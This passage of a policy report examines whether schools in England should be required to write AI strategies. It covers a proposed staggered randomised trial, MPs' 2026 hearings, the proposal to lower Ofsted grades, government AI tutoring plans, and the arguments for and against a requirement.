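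A written strategy could still help in ways these trials did not measure. It might keep a good practice going after an enthusiastic teacher leaves, or stop a school from buying a tool it doesn't need. It could also do harm if leaders used it to commit every department to a poor tool that teachers would otherwise have dropped.

### Do leaders who use AI plan better?

Teach First and Accenture found that schools plan more clearly when their leaders use AI themselves, but without random allocation the comparison can't rule out that planning leads to use. A headteacher whose trust asks for an AI strategy may open ChatGPT for the first time to draft it, and a deputy who takes charge of AI will have to try the tools. A survey taken afterwards would show that both leaders use AI and have plans, even though the plan, or the decision to make one, came first.

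Differences in resources could produce the link between leaders' AI use and planning even if neither caused the other. In a hypothetical group of 100 well-staffed schools, 80 leaders use AI and 30% of schools have a clear plan. In a second group of 100 understaffed schools, 20 leaders use AI and 5% of schools have a plan. Within each group, leaders who use AI are as likely to have a plan as those who don't. Across all 200 schools, however, 25 of the 100 leaders who use AI have a plan (24 + 1), compared with 10 of the 100 who don't (6 + 4). A researcher who ignored staffing would conclude that using AI makes leaders two and a half times as likely to plan.

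Researchers could reduce these problems by asking leaders when they began using AI and when they began planning, and by comparing schools with similar budgets and leadership teams. They would still struggle to measure how interested each leader was to begin with. A randomised trial would be a better test. Researchers would give half of a group of headteachers, chosen at random, training and an hour a week to use AI, without mentioning plans. A year later, they would count the plans in both halves.

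### A staggered trial of strategy support

Researchers could test AI strategies by offering multi-academy trusts support with them in a random order. In the Aila trial, schools signed up individually, so schools in the same trust could be put in different groups. That works for a lesson-planning tool but not for a strategy, which a trust may write for all its schools, so researchers would need to assign whole trusts to groups.

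Suppose 60 trusts without an AI strategy volunteer. An adviser spends a year training each trust's leaders and helping them to write one. Chance decides when each trust starts:

| Trusts | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (20) | Support | Strategy in use | Strategy in use |
| Group B (20) | Waiting | Support | Strategy in use |
| Group C (20) | Waiting | Waiting | Support |

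Every summer, researchers would collect each trust's documents, ask staff what they do in practice, record teachers' total hours and test a sample of pupils without AI. They would compare group A with groups B and C in 2028, then compare groups A and B with group C in 2029. Comparing trusts in the same year would keep researchers from mistaking the general spread of AI for an effect of the support. Every trust would eventually get help, which should make recruitment easier.

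The trial would be better at detecting changes in practice than in learning. Pupils in the same trust tend to have similar scores, so testing more pupils helps less than adding trusts. The following estimate assumes that 100 pupils per trust take the test, that differences between trusts account for 10% of the variation in scores, and that an earlier test explains 60% of the variation both between and within trusts. The variance of a trust's average is then 0.4 × (0.10 + 0.90/100), or 0.0436. With 20 trusts against 40, the standard error is √(0.0436 × (1/20 + 1/40)), or about 0.057 standard deviations. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.16. In its first year, it would probably miss a gain of 0.11, like the one in the science example. But if 60% of supported trusts and 20% of the others moved pupils to tools that give hints instead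 of answers, the difference would be clear.

A positive result would not show whether the written strategy mattered or only the adviser's help. To find out, the researchers could give half of each group the same training and hours of advice without asking them to write anything. In the first year that would compare only ten trusts with ten others, too few to detect any but the largest differences, so the researchers would need more trusts.

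The same records would help show whether planning leads headteachers to use AI more. If headteachers in group A began using AI more than those still waiting, the support for planning would have increased their use, and at least part of the link that Teach First and Accenture reported could run from planning to use.

Some waiting trusts would write a strategy anyway, especially if the government began to require one, and that would shrink the difference between the groups. The tools would also change over the three years, which Harrison and colleagues raise as a problem for any slow trial of AI. That problem matters less here because the support would teach trusts how to choose and check whatever tools were on sale.

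## Evidence to Parliament and the case for and against requiring strategies

Nobody has tested whether having an AI strategy improves a school, but ministers could require strategies without waiting for a trial. Pressure on ministers to act grew in September 2026, when witnesses told MPs that schools wanted clearer rules and two authors proposed that Ofsted mark down schools with weak AI strategies.

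### What MPs heard

The House of Commons Education Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the DfE and can recommend changes but not make them, held hearings on AI and education technology on 7 July, 8 September and 20 October 2026. When the inquiry began in February, Education Business' *New inquiry on technology’s role in education launched* (2026) reported that MPs would consider whether AI might perpetuate inequalities between students. By early November the committee had not published a report, so the DfE had no formal recommendations to answer. The government normally replies within two months of a committee's report.

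The first panel in September consisted of the academics Alison Clark-Wilson and Rebecca Eynon, Darren Northcott of the teachers' union NASUWT, and Pip Sanderson of the National Institute of Teaching. Exam boards and regulators followed. Jordan (2026) reports in *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* that MPs heard leaders and teachers were struggling to respond to AI and wanted "much clearer rules of the road". Experts called the DfE's guidance "quite laissez-faire" and doubted that AI would bring lasting cuts in workload. Jordan does not say who used the word "desperate". It might have come from a union official who hears from members in difficulty, or from a researcher who had heard it in interviews with a sample of headteachers.

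In December 2025 the junior minister Olivia Bailey called the DfE's guidance clear in a written answer about headteachers and governors (Department for Education, *Schools*, 2025). She and the witnesses could both be right. The guidance is fairly clear about the law, but it leaves schools to choose their own uses of AI, which is little help to a headteacher deciding whether Year 8 may use a chatbot for homework. Some of the schools asking for guidance may also not have read what exists, since only about 36% of leaders had used the DfE's support materials by December 2025.

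Two weeks after the hearing, the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, said in an interview published by Tes (*Helen Hayes*, 2026) that schools "urgently need" an AI framework. A framework could be national rules, such as the ages at which pupils may use particular tools, or a template for each school's own plan. Detailed national rules would leave schools with less to decide, so Hayes was not necessarily asking for 20,000 schools to each write an AI strategy.

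### How much weight testimony can bear

A hearing can reveal problems that nobody has thought to count, but it can't show how many schools are desperate, because committees invite witnesses for their knowledge or position. Kester Brewin, a former teacher who works at the Institute for the Future of Work, told the Education Committee (*The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, 2026) that some schools had used AI to cut marking and then set more assessments. He heard this from colleagues, and it may be rare, but a survey that asked only about time spent on each piece of marking would miss it.

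Witnesses have quoted conflicting figures on students' use of AI, which need checking. At the July hearing, John Roberts, interim chief executive of Oak National Academy, said that 93% of pupils of GCSE or A-level age had used AI for revision or schoolwork. Rose Luckin, an emeritus professor at University College London, then cited a questionnaire for students arriving at several UK universities the previous October, in which just over 60% had ever used AI. Many of those students would have been taking A-levels a few months earlier. Luckin told MPs that the data were contradictory, and nobody at the hearing resolved the difference.

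Roberts also said that Aila, Oak's lesson-planning assistant, saved its users about three hours a week. He described this as Oak's own evidence and said an independent trial would report later in the year. That trial found a saving of 49 minutes. Its comparison group spent only about three hours and 20 minutes a week on planning, so a saving of three hours would have removed nearly all of it. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because the trial covered only primary teachers and included those who rarely opened the tool. Even so, MPs had good reason to wait for the trial before relying on Oak's figure. At the same hearing, David Monis-Weston of Purposeful Ventures, a not-for-profit that works with education charities, said there was no evidence that AI was significantly reducing workload.

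### The proposal to lower Ofsted grades

Anthony Seldon, a historian and former headmaster of Wellington College, and Tim Bunting, a venture capitalist, made the most forceful proposal in a report for the think tank Public First on 22 September. Greensheets' *Benefits of AI will be ‘squandered’ without urgent action, report warns* (2026) describes their ten-point plan. They want Ofsted to downgrade schools and colleges that are not implementing an effective AI strategy. They also want the prime minister to give a major speech on AI in education before the end of 2026, because they believe education policy changes only when a prime minister makes it a personal priority.

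Seldon and Bunting wanted a "rapid response unit" to take temporary charge of AI in education and to be running by 1 November, less than six weeks after they published. Greensheets places the unit inside the DfE, while Lucas (2026), in *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report*, writes that responsibility would be "stripped" from the department and given to a unit under an external expert. Perhaps the unit would sit in the department's building but not answer to the department's usual managers.

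The plan would also reform assessment, with pupils sitting a small number of supervised exams and AI supporting continuous evaluation of the rest of their work. That would greatly strengthen the case for compulsory strategies, because schools would need to decide who checks software that contributes to pupils' grades.

Public First polled 4,000 young people in England for the report:

- 87% had used an AI tool, rising to 90% of those aged 13 to 14.
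- 38% said they were better at using AI than their teachers.
- 9% thought schools and universities were preparing them "very well" for a future with AI.
- About two-thirds thought schools and universities had a responsibility to teach them to use AI tools.

Tes' *AI-savvy students may not see school as ‘legitimate use’ of time* (2026) reports the third result as fewer than one in ten believing that education is preparing them for a world with AI. This omits the words "very well", and so overlooks anyone who thought their school was doing a fairly good job. The 38% also measures confidence rather than skill. A 14-year-old who can quickly get an essay from a chatbot may feel more skilled than a teacher who notices that two of its quotations are invented.

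The poll is decent evidence that pupils use AI and want to learn about it, but much weaker evidence for lowering Ofsted grades. This is because pupils seldom know what plans their school has, and better computing lessons might satisfy many of them without an AI strategy.

Enforcing the proposal immediately would also be impractical. If the 2% figure is roughly right, inspectors would mark down about 98% of schools, or about 75% if they also accepted digital technology strategies that cover AI. Parents would learn very little about any one school from a grade that fell for nearly everyone, so Ofsted would have to give schools a year or two's notice.

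Inspectors would then need a way to recognise an "effective" strategy. Ofsted studied early adopters and found that very few had a strategy beyond the pilot stage and hardly any could show an effect on learning, so some of the country's most enthusiastic schools would fail a strict test.

A government spokesperson replied that ministers took AI "incredibly seriously" and that a refreshed curriculum would give pupils digital skills and teach them to spot disinformation. In the reply Greensheets quotes, the spokesperson mentioned neither Ofsted nor the proposed unit.

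### Proposals from teachers and researchers

On the same day, the Education Policy Institute's *How can we empower teachers to use AI without undermining their professionalism* (2026) summarised a roundtable that the institute held in July with the National Education Union. Trust leaders, academics and other experts discussed how teachers could use AI without weakening their professional judgement or their relationships with pupils. The institute argues that teachers have adopted AI faster than many schools can write policies for it. It cites the union's finding that half of teachers had a school policy on AI for "staff and students", although only 31% reported policies for both. Because the paper records a discussion co-hosted by a teachers' union, it is better evidence of what the profession worries about than of how common the problems are.

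In a joint statement of 14 January 2026, published by the Scottish teaching union EIS (2026), nine unions called on government, employers and technology companies to involve educators and their unions at every stage of adopting AI. The signatories included the school leaders' union NAHT. NASUWT lists "a strategic and participatory approach" among its principles for AI, alongside protecting teachers' jobs. A strategy that a headteacher wrote alone would meet only the strategic part of that principle.

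The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, instead asked the DfE to keep reviewing the evidence and to update its guidance with the help of experts. One team of officials following the research would cost less than thousands of deputy heads each trying to do so.

Free leadership training, such as the Big AI Project, is a gentler way to get schools to plan than requiring a strategy. Teach First and Accenture found that 63% of leaders see a lack of confidence or skills as the main barrier, which training could address. However, voluntary training tends to attract people who are already interested, so the schools with no plan may be the last to sign up.

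### The government's plans

The government has many AI policies for education. The DfE lists a five-point plan for AI in education, a store of content for AI tools to draw on, benchmarks, product safety standards, and trials of technology and AI tutoring in a 2026 written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Education*. The revised computing curriculum will cover AI, and the statutory guidance on relationships, sex and health education has included deepfakes since September 2026. Roberts told the Education Committee that the "ingredients of a good AI strategy for education are assembling". Nearly all of these measures are things that government provides to schools or asks of companies, and none requires a school to plan for AI.

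AI tutoring is the most contested part. The DfE and the technology department are working with eight companies to develop tools for disadvantaged pupils, and Roberts is one of the officials responsible for the programme. Futurism, which mocks the idea, puts the number of pupils at 450,000. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that human tutors want the government to consult them before the rollout, and that their professional body fears the tools will lack human oversight. Tutors stand to lose work, but their concern is reasonable. The Eedi trial's good results are weak evidence for a tutor that works alone, although Medly's pupils did gain without human checks.

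Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a non-profit that certifies how AI companies obtain their training data, objects to giving the poorest pupils tools whose effects are so poorly understood. Monis-Weston raised a similar concern with the Education Committee, saying that a school that cannot recruit a physics teacher might give its pupils an AI tutor instead, and that those pupils often have the least help at home. He added that many early studies had reported results only for children who used the tools properly. Roberts accepted that the software had helped higher attainers in some trials and lower attainers in others, and said that much depended on how schools introduced it.

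Neil Selwyn of Monash University in Australia warned of another problem. His research has found teachers doing a lot of hidden work to keep AI tutors running, like the staff who hover around supermarket self-checkouts. A school that brings in an AI tutor needs to decide who will supervise it and what that person will stop doing to make time. The government could require such a plan from schools joining the programme, which would be a much narrower requirement than an AI strategy for every school.

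Ministers have also sent mixed signals. On 17 November, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported Paul Waugh's reply to a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots". Taken literally, his statement conflicts with guidance that lets schools choose their own uses of generative AI, and is hard to reconcile with a national programme of AI tutors. Waugh may have meant only pupils' use of general chatbots, but headteachers whose strategies rely on a chatbot would need to know whether he did.

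### The case for requiring a strategy

**Unequal access.** Crowley-Carbery and West argue that without intervention England risks entrenching a new educational divide, and they have survey evidence of a gap between private and state schools. Witnesses described the causes of such gaps. Josh Hillman of the Nuffield Foundation, which funds education research, told the Education Committee that about 45% of families with children lack the devices, internet connection and digital skills they need. Brewin said that AI companies may charge by the amount of text their software processes, and that a sudden price rise would hurt a school with no spare money far more than a rich one.

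These facts support the claim that access is unequal, but a compulsory strategy might not make it more equal. A plan can help a school spend its money better, but it doesn't provide more money for laptops. If every state school had to write one, the gap in resources would remain. Selwyn told MPs that disadvantaged pupils need investment in people, resources and time. Crowley-Carbery and West themselves start with national infrastructure, including a secure digital identity for every pupil.

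The EDDS Institute's auditors compared what suppliers' documents claimed about school technology with how the systems behaved. In its evidence to the committee, the institute reported several cases with implications for safeguarding or regulation. It withheld the suppliers' names for legal and market reasons, so a school can't tell from the evidence whether it uses one of the products.

Few schools have anyone who could carry out such an audit, with or without a strategy. Compulsory safety standards for suppliers, which the DfE proposed in November, would be a more direct remedy and would also protect pupils in badly organised schools. But schools would still have to make some decisions themselves. Roberts gave the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which ends with two young people killing themselves. A pupil who discusses the ending with a chatbot for homework may be analysing the play or in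 distress. The school has to decide in advance when the software should alert an adult, and which adult will respond in the evening.

**Clear responsibility.** Samira Sadeghi of the Confederation of School Trusts wants boards to answer for a school's use of AI, which is difficult if nobody in the school is responsible for reporting to them. The Sutton Trust found that 57% of state school teachers knew of no one with clear responsibility for monitoring AI. This is probably the best-supported of the three arguments, because it rests on a large survey and requiring schools to name someone would address the problem directly. But schools could do that in one line of a policy, without a full strategy.

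### The case against

The first drawback of a requirement would be the time it takes from school leaders. Suppose a decent strategy takes 40 hours of senior staff time to write. A multi-academy trust with 20 schools could write one for all of them, which works out at two hours per school. A village primary outside a trust would have to find all 40 hours, perhaps from a headteacher who also teaches two days a week. These figures are made up, but New Zealand's small schools did lag behind its large ones in writing AI policies. Supporters of a requirement could reply that AI will save enough time to make up for this, but the experts who spoke to MPs in September were not convinced that it will.

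Training also takes time away from other work. Monis-Weston told the Education Committee that schools could use the time they spend training teachers on new devices to teach them to give better feedback instead. He was talking about classroom technology in general, but a school with five training days a year and a new duty to train staff in AI faces the same choice.

A requirement may also lead schools to write strategies to satisfy inspectors. New Zealand made assessment policies compulsory, but pupils still met different rules in different classrooms. Headteachers in England might be tempted to use a chatbot, which could write a plausible eight-page AI strategy in under a minute. Seldon and Bunting might answer that they want Ofsted to judge whether schools are *implementing* a strategy, which a document alone cannot prove. To judge that, inspectors would have to talk to staff and watch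 lessons, leaving them less time for everything else they inspect.

Plans also go out of date quickly. Monis-Weston told MPs that language models could confidently be described as bad at maths 18 months earlier, but that the newest were exceptionally good at it. Roberts said that a new version of a model can be worse than the last at particular tasks, such as writing multiple-choice questions with convincing wrong answers. A strategy that listed approved uses in early 2025 would by now be too restrictive in some places and too permissive in others. Inspection could make this worse if a school wrote its plan for one visit and then left it unchanged for several years. A plan with a settled aim and an annual review would date more slowly.

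Some objections concern schools' freedom to decide. Roberts wants to trust teachers to adapt what AI gives them. Selwyn doubts that research will ever identify a technology that works everywhere, because a use that succeeds in one classroom may fail in another. If he is right, the government cannot specify what a good strategy contains. It could still require schools to have a plan and leave the contents to them, but it would have to accept some plans with very little in them.

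A requirement would also have to allow plans to use very little AI. Selwyn told the committee that Norway had announced a near ban on AI for pupils up to 13 and that Los Angeles was restricting screen time in schools. An English primary school might study the same evidence and decide to keep AI away from its pupils altogether. That is a strategy, and possibly a good one, but it is unclear whether it would satisfy Seldon and Bunting's proposal, since they want schools to adopt AI's benefits widely and soon.

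### Smaller requirements

The DfE could ask for less than a separate AI strategy, such as a page on AI in the digital technology strategy that it already wants every school to have by 2030. This would spare schools a new document but have the same weaknesses as the existing standard. A school could comply with a page that nobody reads, and inspectors do not grade schools against the standard.

If ministers wanted to go further, they could introduce the duty to schools in a random order, as in a staggered trial, so that Parliament could see its effects before it applied to every school. This would cost little more than introducing it everywhere at once, but ministers would have to admit publicly that they did not yet know whether the duty would work.
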